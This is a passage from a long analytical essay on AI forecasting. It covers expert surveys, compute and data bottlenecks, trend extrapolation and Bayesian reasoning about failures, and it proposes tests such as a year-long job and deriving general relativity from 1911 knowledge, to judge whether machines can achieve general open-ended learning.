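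$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=\tfrac18$$

so a forecaster in 2016, sixty years after the field's founding conference, had good reason to suspect that the original figure was too high. The same forecaster should also have looked for signs that the yearly chance was now rising.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing they consider much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and his AI collaborators proved 14 years later.

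### What a track record can show

Many old forecasts are too vague to score, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* when he tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. Simon's chess prediction is unusually easy to judge because it names a task and a date. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, raised the problem in a 1961 debate after Minsky had offered bets on what computers would eventually do, saying, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

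A claim that machines will never do something can be settled only by being proved wrong. Any list of settled claims of this kind therefore contains only failures, even if most of the unsettled ones are correct. Dreyfus's claim about chess and LeCun's about the table were wrong, but they don't give us a failure rate to apply to the claim that machines will never achieve general open-ended learning.

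A fairer comparison would start from every prediction that sceptics and optimists made in a given year about named tasks and dates, including those since forgotten. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five famous cases, including Dreyfus's, and concluded that experts tend to be overconfident. That may well be true in general, but famous cases are a poor sample because bold claims are more likely to become famous. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI publications gave no forecast of human-level AI.

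Some famous failed predictions may never have been made. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", and people have repeated the line ever since. Minsky said the journalist had made it up. The same article contained clear errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon.

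A person's bad forecasts also don't refute their proofs. Minsky was far too optimistic in 1967, but the theorems in *Perceptrons* are still correct. Likewise, Dreyfus's mistakes don't count against Landgrebe and Smith's argument or the Ingenia Theorem. Where those arguments fail, they fail because of particular steps in them. A track record matters more when a conclusion depends on someone's judgement, as did Dreyfus's view that the boundary was near and Minsky's view that adding layers wouldn't help.

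We can still learn from the old mistakes which inferences to distrust. Several sceptics saw that the methods they knew couldn't do a task and concluded that no method could. Rapaport makes the same objection to Landgrebe and Smith. Many optimists assumed that success with a simple system was the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine, which a 1982 article in Fortune called the "first-step fallacy". Anyone who treats the proofs of 2026 as a sign that continual learning must be close is making a similar assumption, and needs separate evidence that progress on proofs brings progress on continual learning.

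## Trends, bottlenecks and expert forecasts

People who think machine learning will eventually produce general open-ended learning usually say it hasn't done so yet because something is in short supply. Today's methods need too much data, the best text is running out, computers and electricity cost a lot, and some skills are hard to practise. Such shortages can delay a technology for decades without making it impossible, and researchers can often measure how fast they are easing.

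### How much experience a model needs

LeCun has said that AI systems understand the physical world less well than a house cat does. He also often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Florida requires teenage learners to complete 50 hours of supervised driving, which comes to 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as many, although they were already competent when they drove many of those miles.

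The gap for text is similar. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20, while a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as many. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the ratio at a million to one but didn't explain how he got it.

These ratios depend heavily on what counts as experience. By LeCun's own count of raw bytes, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a large language model. A teenage driver has spent sixteen years watching things move, with a brain shaped by evolution. People may learn to drive quickly largely because they have already learned so much else. If so, a machine with broader experience might also need less practice.

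According to Patel, optimists answer the objection about efficiency by arguing that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so what matters is how quickly the model learns within a session. By that measure, models have caught up with people in at least one setting, ARC Prize's games, where GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person. Inefficient training is a more serious problem when there is little experience to learn from.

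### Text, chips and electricity

Text is the best-known example. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite an estimate that language models will have used up the available high-quality public text at some point between 2026 and 2032. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, was itself mostly the work of language models, which drafted it under the authors' direction.)

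Developers have partly got round the limited supply of human-written text by having models practise on problems whose answers a program can check, so that a model produces much of its own training data. The first reasoning models trained this way came out in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of training. Progress therefore sped up while text was expected to be getting scarce. Reasoning models still start out as models trained on human text, so the practice supplements that text but doesn't replace it.

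Computing power has grown much faster than the supply of text. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has risen four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and big technology companies now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure.

That growth can't continue for long. At fivefold a year, training computation would rise 3,125-fold in five years. Even if chips became ten times as efficient in that time, a training run of the same length would need more than 300 times as much power. A run that draws 100 megawatts today would need about 31 gigawatts, roughly Britain's average electricity use.

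Limited electricity supply could slow progress considerably, but it's a poor argument that machine learning can never achieve general open-ended learning. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so this kind of learning doesn't inherently require a power station. It may require one with present chips and algorithms, but that would be a limit of current methods.

### Skills that are hard to practise

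AI companies are betting that practice can replace text, and that a model trained on millions of tasks with checkable results will acquire general problem-solving skills. Patel argues that the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that a computer can run many attempts at once in a simulator that always behaves the same way and can be reset.

Programming meets both conditions. A developer can remove a feature from a piece of software, give a thousand agents identical copies and reward those that restore it. Ordinary computer use meets only the first. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon, but the company would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

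Repetition matters because early successes are rare. If a model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from after a thousand attempts, and more than a 99% chance after five thousand. Identical starting points also let the training program work out which decision made the difference. An entrepreneur has neither advantage, because it may take years to find out whether a business has worked, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed.

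Patel says companies could build copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications for agents to practise on. Building these copies takes a lot of human work now, but he expects agents' computer use to improve quickly once AI can write accurate copies itself. He doesn't see a similar way to train agents to win elections, argue court cases or build a space-launch company.

His example doesn't isolate the cause very well. As he acknowledges, models also get less training on good visual data, and video fills their context faster than text does. If agents improved sharply after practising on copied websites, that would be much better evidence for his explanation.

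It also isn't clear how far skills learned in simulators carry over to tasks without simulators, which Patel calls an open empirical question. He takes Dario Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts can do worse on long ones as a hint that skills may not carry over well. But the remark is about the length of the input, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. Mathematics is more encouraging, since models that practised on problems with known answers went on to solve problems that nobody had solved.

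Patel's solution is for models to keep learning from the work they do for users. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and almost none of that experience improves the model. He doubts that training in simulators will produce general learning, but he thinks machine learning will achieve it in time, because he expects learning on the job to be the next big breakthrough.

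Robots face the same difficulty. A robot practising in the real world can't run faster than real time, and it can break things. Simulators are quicker but may be unrealistic. In a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asks whether simulated agents are "doomed to succeed", meaning their success may not carry over to the real world. The report's robotics chapter still finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level physical skills.

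Researchers have made some progress on robots that need less practice. Transformer describes a robot that moved objects on command although it had never seen those particular objects. It was controlled by V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta built along the lines LeCun favours. The robot is still far less capable than a cat, but the result suggests that watching video can replace some of the trial and error.

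### Falling costs

Better algorithms can ease several of these shortages at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. If computation also grows fivefold a year, effective computation grows 30-fold a year, or 27,000-fold in three years.

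Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, rather than computation, has recently dominated the growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. If so, estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on those figures are probably too low.

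So a shortage of electricity might slow progress less than the growth in computation suggests. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. If so, a shortage could also slow improvements in algorithms.

Using a model has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall is unusually fast, since the average rate would give at most a 47-fold fall over the same period.

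Neither trend measures sample efficiency. A new design could cut the computation for each training step to a sixth and still need 30 trillion tokens. Cheaper models allow far more practice attempts for the same money, which helps with tasks that a computer can repeat, but much less with a task like running for election, where attempts are scarce.

### What a trend line assumes

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026 on METR's stricter version, which requires 80% success.

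If a horizon $h_0$ doubles every $d$ months, the time needed to reach a longer horizon $H$ is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

Suppose we want a model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at seven months each. Making the task ten times longer adds only about two years, but changes in the rate matter much more. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be under four years, and if each took 10% more, it would be over eight. With only a few years of data, it is hard to tell which of these cases is right.

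Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the best model without reasoning training scored about 133 in September 2024, and such models were gaining 6 points a year. Extending that trend would have given a score of about 143 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Progress sped up in this case, but the next change in the rate could as easily be a slowdown.

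Extrapolating from a benchmark also assumes that progress on it leads to open-ended learning. No score on Epoch AI's index marks the point at which a system can keep learning indefinitely. METR's time horizon seems more relevant, since a year-long job usually requires a person to learn a good deal along the way, but a model that already knew everything the job required could do it without learning. EdgeBench does measure learning speed, and found that it doubled every three months, but its agents start each task afresh, so the trend doesn't show whether they can build on what they learn from one task to the next.

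### What surveys ask, and what happens to "never"

Surveys collect judgements that trend lines leave out, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest survey by the research group AI Impacts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied.

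One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the 2047 date far more often.

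Another change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would surpass people at every task within a fixed number of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The others named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years.

The survey handles doubts about whether the breakthrough will *ever* come rather badly. When someone answered "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. This made no difference to the results, but the analysis misses less extreme doubts altogether. Suppose two respondents both put the chance at 10% within ten years, 30% within twenty and 50% within forty. If the breakthrough hasn't come by then, one expects it to come later, while the other thinks it never will. The analysis fits both with the same curve, which eventually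 reaches 100%.

In an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), 170 respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They could also answer "never". About 16% did so for the 90% level, 4% for the 50% level and only two people for the 10% level. Those who chose "never" at 90% may just have been unwilling to be that confident, and only the two who chose it at 10% came close to claiming that such machines are impossible in principle. The averages left out the "never" answers, so the average dates look earlier than the respondents' views justify.

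Grace ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods said that the results were coming soon and that such forecasts should be treated as rough estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports two forecasts from a panel questioned in April and May 2026: the chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and when they expected this if it happened at all. AGI here means an affordable system that does nearly all non-physical work better than a professional who outperforms about 90% of colleagues. The median expert put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records on shorter-range questions, also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

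The 2050 date is therefore conditional. Multiplying the medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2058. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people. The remaining 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100, a panel that can't agree and any disaster that stops research, as well as "never", so it doesn't measure belief in impossibility.

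The result sceptics cite most often comes from the AAAI report. The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The 475 people surveyed were mostly academics and could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robotics, for example.

This is a claim about method. The question didn't cover whether another approach could work or how long that might take, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible would give the same answer as someone who expects it in five years after one new idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is an example of the second kind. He says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", but he left OpenAI to build superintelligence.

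The term "current approaches" has also become harder to define since 2025. Reasoning training, long-term notes and teams of agents all build on language models, and a respondent could count them either as more scaling or as something new. If a system with several such additions became a general open-ended learner, both sides could claim they were right.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Some forecasters now expect AGI within months or a few years. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top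 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Even if the method claim is right and language models with frozen weights can't become general open-ended learners, they might still do the research that finds a method that works. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view, that current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors. The mathematical results of 2026 make that view harder to defend, but designing a new kind of learner differs from proving a theorem, because experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and it may be unclear for years whether a new design was worth pursuing.

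Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar forecast on 25 November. He put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, a lower standard than outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile.

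Differences in definition therefore explain part of the gap between these forecasts and the expert panel's 2050. The panel also answered before most of the year's results, but it seems to have expected a slowdown even then. Its median expert gave even odds that a model would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. If METR's stricter horizon had kept doubling every seven months from May 2026, it would have passed eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters, who said 2028, were closer to the trend.

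Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about the effects of better models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from 10 November, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations, more than the technology, will determine how fast it changes the world. There is some precedent for this in research cited by Sarma and colleagues, which shows that American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity.

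Their view could be right even if a machine could learn anything, since hospitals, courts and companies could still be slow to use it. The three also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones, which is close to Patel's concern. If Patel is right that the most useful lessons come from real work, slow adoption would delay AI's learning as well as its effects, because models would have less real work to learn from.

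### When forecasters agree

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is fairly undemanding. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does somewhat, but the methods aren't very independent, because the people answering surveys and betting in markets see the same new models and benchmark charts and read one another's forecasts.

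The revisions suggest that earlier forecasts were too cautious. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction is a sign that people have been slow to react. It isn't a reason to extrapolate the trend in the forecasts.

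We can already check some forecasts about mathematics. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The 2023 respondents also expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, and so far nothing has shown that estimate to be too long.

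Accurate forecasts for the next year don't show whose longer-term forecasts are right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmark scores. The median forecaster in that survey also expected human-level AI by 2030. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as people who expected it much later. Both groups expected similar scores in the near term, but they disagreed about how much such scores matter.

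Agreement among AI researchers is even weaker evidence about whether general open-ended learning is impossible in principle. People who think the goal is impossible are less likely to spend their careers on AI, and most of these surveys asked only for a date. The rarity of "never" as an answer does show that few of the people who build and study these systems know of a decisive obstacle. But few of them are likely to have studied the arguments about complex systems or intractable learning in detail, and a flaw in those arguments would matter much more than survey results.

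## What observations would separate the two positions

A single machine that became a general open-ended learner would refute the claim that this is impossible in principle. Continued failure is much harder to interpret, because people on both sides expect it for a while. If no machine has succeeded by December 2036, that will match the expectations of those who think it is impossible and of those who think it is possible but will take a long time.

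### Ten more years without success

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little failure may prove. Suppose an undecided person gives "impossible" a probability of 0.3 and "far off" a probability of 0.7. If "far off" is true, success has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, so the chance of ten years without it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If "impossible" is true, ten years of failure are certain. Bayes' rule then gives

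$$P(\text{impossible}\mid\text{ten failures})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times0.95^{10}}\approx0.42$$

After a decade without success, "far off" is still more likely than "impossible." At this rate, it would take about 74 years of failure for the probability of "impossible" to reach 0.95.

The result depends heavily on the yearly chance:

| Yearly chance if "far off" is true | "Impossible" after 10 years | "Impossible" after 30 years |
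|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.80 | over 0.99 |

Failure is therefore evidence mainly against people who expected success soon, and it may not add much support to the claim that success is impossible in principle. If we split the 0.7 equally between "soon", with a 20% chance of success each year, and "slow", with a 1% chance, ten years of failure lower the probability of "soon" from 0.35 to 0.06. But "slow" rises to 0.48, and "impossible" only to 0.46. An optimist can keep lowering the yearly chance after each disappointment, which is a good reason to ask for that number in advance.

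### Evidence that could come sooner

Smaller observations can count for more than a decade of waiting, as long as the two sides give them different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic blames a particular weakness on a permanent barrier. Using invented numbers again, say the weakness has a 60% chance of disappearing within two years if the barrier doesn't exist, and a 30% chance if it does, since a partial remedy might hide the weakness. If the weakness disappears, the probability of "impossible" falls from 0.30 to 0.18. If it persists, the probability rises to 0.43, about as much as ten years of failure raised it in the first example.

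Overcoming a weakness counts against a sceptic's proposed barrier only if the sceptic said beforehand that the barrier caused the weakness. The gains from practice that appeared on EBR-bench between July and October 2026 count against anyone who thought frozen weights made such gains impossible. They are little evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, who accept that machines can have partial models of complex systems.

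It also matters whether anyone knows why a system fails. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" language model trained only on text from before 1931. Software had transcribed most of that text from scanned pages, with many errors. In controlled experiments, training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A failure with a known cause like this is poor evidence of a permanent limit. A weakness that remained after researchers had removed every cause they could find would be stronger evidence.

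Testers should also give people the tasks they give models. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model data from many simulated planetary systems. All the systems obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but the model produced a different, incorrect law for each one. This seems to be a weakness, but we don't know how many people would find the single law from the same data. Astronomers had Kepler's laws for decades before Newton explained them.

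When a sceptic relies on a proof, researchers can check whether it covers the data that machines encounter in practice. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Hassabis argues that most things in nature, from cells to mountains, have a stable structure that evolved and survived. He thinks a neural network could probably learn such structure. But stability isn't enough, because a cipher with a fixed key is stable and still infeasible to learn. A better check is to measure how the resources needed for learning grow with the size of the problem. If doubling the size of a natural problem roughly quadruples the resources each time, the problem looks tractable over that range. If every ten extra parts multiply the resources by a thousand, van Rooij and colleagues' infeasibility claim would look much stronger for that kind of problem.

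### A year in one job

In February 2026 Hassabis complained that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). A direct test of continual learning would be to have a system do a real job for a year without engineers intervening.

The job could be answering customers' technical questions about a company's software. One copy of the system does this work every day and keeps what it learns, in notes or in its weights. Each month the testers start a fresh copy, give it the company's manuals, and test both copies on a few hundred new problems from the same pool. How far the experienced copy outscores the fresh one shows how much it has learned on the job. New and experienced human employees take the same test.

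Using more problems makes the comparison between the copies more precise. If the copies score 70% and 55% on 100 problems each, the margin of error on the 15-point lead is about 13 points. With 400 problems each, it is about 7 points.

The two sides should predict how long the lead keeps growing, because a brief gain wouldn't distinguish their positions. If the method claim about frozen weights is right, a note-taking system should level off well before a person does. If the in-principle claim is right, every system should, including those that update their weights. If the only-in-time claim is right, each generation should keep improving for longer than the last, until one improves for as long as a good employee does.

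Either side could explain away a result that went against it. If the system did well, a sceptic could say that it already had the skills from training, or that the company's staff had taught it. Comparing it with the fresh copy would answer much of the first objection, because both had the same training. A log of every conversation and change to the system would help with the second. If the system did badly, an optimist could blame the setup, as the auditors of EBR-bench did with some justification. So the optimist should choose the setup, try it out on a different job, and then agree not to blame it for a bad result.

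Sarma and colleagues suggest simpler triggers for abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. These are sensible reasons to revise a predicted date, but a system might do both without learning anything on the job.

### Environments that keep changing

Landgrebe and Smith deserve some credit for predicting that machines will fail on continually renewed data, since they could have argued that machines will never achieve general open-ended learning and made no short-term predictions.

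A fair test would have to change the rules of a task as well as its questions, because Landgrebe and Smith's theory is about environments that themselves change. A fresh set of chess puzzles every month keeps the answers out of the training data, but the game stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models have made measurable progress on benchmarks with refreshed questions. Testers could record how far a system's score falls after each rule change, how long the system takes to recover, and whether it recovers faster from later changes.

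Landgrebe and Smith should predict that people will recover but machines won't, at least until engineers step in. Those who think general open-ended learning will just take time should predict that machines will recover too, perhaps slowly at first, and that later generations of machines will recover faster.

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is hard to test because they are also confident that nobody can design a test of reliability under sustained change without developers optimising for it. If they are right, the test meant to confirm their prediction can't exist, and they could attribute any success to optimisation. To make the prediction testable, they would have to accept a particular test as good enough before seeing the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend useful safeguards, including questions that a program generates during the test, strict limits on who can see the hidden material,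 and evaluators from outside the leading AI companies.

Running a small online shop for a year, as its suppliers, customers and legal obligations change, would be harder to dismiss as a "logic system" than playing a computer game. The task has to be one that ordinary people manage, which rules out beating the stock market. Optimists also need to say when, or with which generation of systems, they expect a pass. Otherwise they can answer every failure by saying the next model will do better.

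### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Hassabis proposed the best-known test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

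The system would have a considerable head start, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that, within a small region, gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration. The system would still need to find equations that describe how matter curves space and time.

Testers could check those equations against numbers. Astronomers already knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In general relativity, the extra shift in each orbit is

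$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, $a$ is half the long axis of the orbit, and $e$ measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this gives about $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century. A system could also get this number by adjusting Newton's law to fit Mercury, so it should have to predict the bending of starlight by the sun as well. Einstein's own 1911 calculation of the bending gave only half the right value. A system that merely repeated the physics of 1911 would make the same mistake.

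The early attempts have mostly failed. Science and Technology Daily, summarising a report in *Nature*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on material from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists and of Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Only someone who already knew the answer would have picked out that remark. In a proper test, the system would have to choose its own final answer from a fixed number of attempts.

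These models are also weak by current standards. Levine and colleagues' model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what a large modern model uses. It couldn't take the 1911 test because its training text, which dates from before 1931, includes general relativity. When shown example programs, it could write only one-line programs and make small changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models of this kind do better, but the improvement is slow.

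Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which is still far less than a large model now uses, so an optimist could blame a failure on the shortage of text. That excuse is fair if the optimist claims that machines can discover new physics, but less convincing if the claim is that they learn as efficiently as people, because Einstein read a tiny fraction of that amount.

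If a system passed, sceptics would suspect that modern information had leaked into its training. Levine and colleagues call vintage models free of contamination "by construction", which is true only if every document is correctly dated and has no later footnotes. Their own model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used a modern Claude model to grade its answers during later training, which could also have introduced modern ideas.

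*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers two checks for leaks, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, which should increase for events after the cutoff date. The other uses questions about each event, and correct answers about later ones suggest a leak. Both would detect a large leak of modern text. But one misdated encyclopedia article on relativity could ruin the 1911 test while hardly affecting either score, so outsiders would also need to search the training data for the relevant physics.

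Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet. Researchers could then use the best current models without needing a historical library. They would have to run the test before the discovery became widely known, but they could repeat it with a new discovery each time.

Different sceptics should draw different conclusions from the 1911 test. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little data to work from. His claim is about one method, so if a language model failed the test and a different kind of machine passed, he would be right and Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong. If every machine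 failed for a few years, the result would fit both views and the only-in-time claim.

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a theory like Einstein's. Marcus predicts that no such system will exist this decade, while Hassabis now expects one within two to three years. They can't both be right, and because they share a definition, neither can later defend a wrong prediction by saying he meant something else by AGI.

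The test is less suitable for measuring general open-ended learning. Almost everyone alive in 1911 would have failed it, yet they could all learn new things. A machine might also derive general relativity and then never learn anything else. Passing would refute the claim that machines can't invent a new scientific framework, but only something like the year-long job would show whether they can keep acquiring skills.

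### Having an ability and certifying it

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) challenges all such tests by arguing that nothing is general in an absolute sense, and that no algorithm can certify that a system is general even relative to a given set of tasks.

His first point is about averages. Write $\mu$ for how often each kind of task comes up. The average performance of an agent $A$ with resources $B$ is

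$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)]$$

where $\Pi$ is the agent's score on a task $\tau$. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on paperwork and 0.2 on plumbing. If 90% of its tasks are paperwork, its average is 0.83. If 90% are plumbing, its average is 0.27. Whether it counts as general therefore depends on $\mu$, and Majumdar says that the same is true of people.

He concludes that forecasts of AGI are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. But the claim that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI has the same defect, so his argument doesn't favour either side. Both sides can fix this by naming the tasks, which the tests above also require.

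Majumdar's proof also doesn't support his claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a general agent stop being general. In the proof, he shifts more weight onto tasks the agent fails than the whole failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows a 5% failure rate and an agent currently fails 1% of tasks, changing less than 4% of the mix can't push it over the limit.

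The argument about certification uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can find out about other programs. The idea is roughly this:

1. Take a general agent and any program $P$.
2. Build a new agent that runs $P$ until it stops and then behaves like the general agent.
3. If $P$ stops, the new agent is general. If $P$ runs forever, the new agent never does anything.
4. A perfect certifier could therefore work out whether $P$ stops, and no program can do that for every $P$.

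The first step needs a general agent to exist. Majumdar explicitly assumes that at least one agent has the property and at least one doesn't. If general agents were impossible, a certifier could answer "no" every time and always be right. So the theorem can't support the claim that general agents are impossible in principle, because it assumes that at least one exists.

The theorem applies only if the list of tasks is endless or the tasks have no time limit. Majumdar's definition includes limits on time and other resources, so if the list of tasks is finite, a certifier can run the agent on all of them and add up the scores.

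A system can have an ability even if no general method can certify it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have written sorting programs that work and have proved many of them correct one at a time. Evolution produced people who could learn without first certifying that they could. Majumdar concludes that an AI system can't improve itself by a process that relies on certifying its own generality. That may be true, but a system could instead test each new version on a sample of tasks and keep the better one.

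Testing a system on a random sample of tasks, like examining a doctor, gives good evidence of ability but not certainty. If a system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from an agreed pool, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the pool. It could still be hopeless at something that comes up once in 10,000 tasks, since 300 draws would miss that about 97% of the time.
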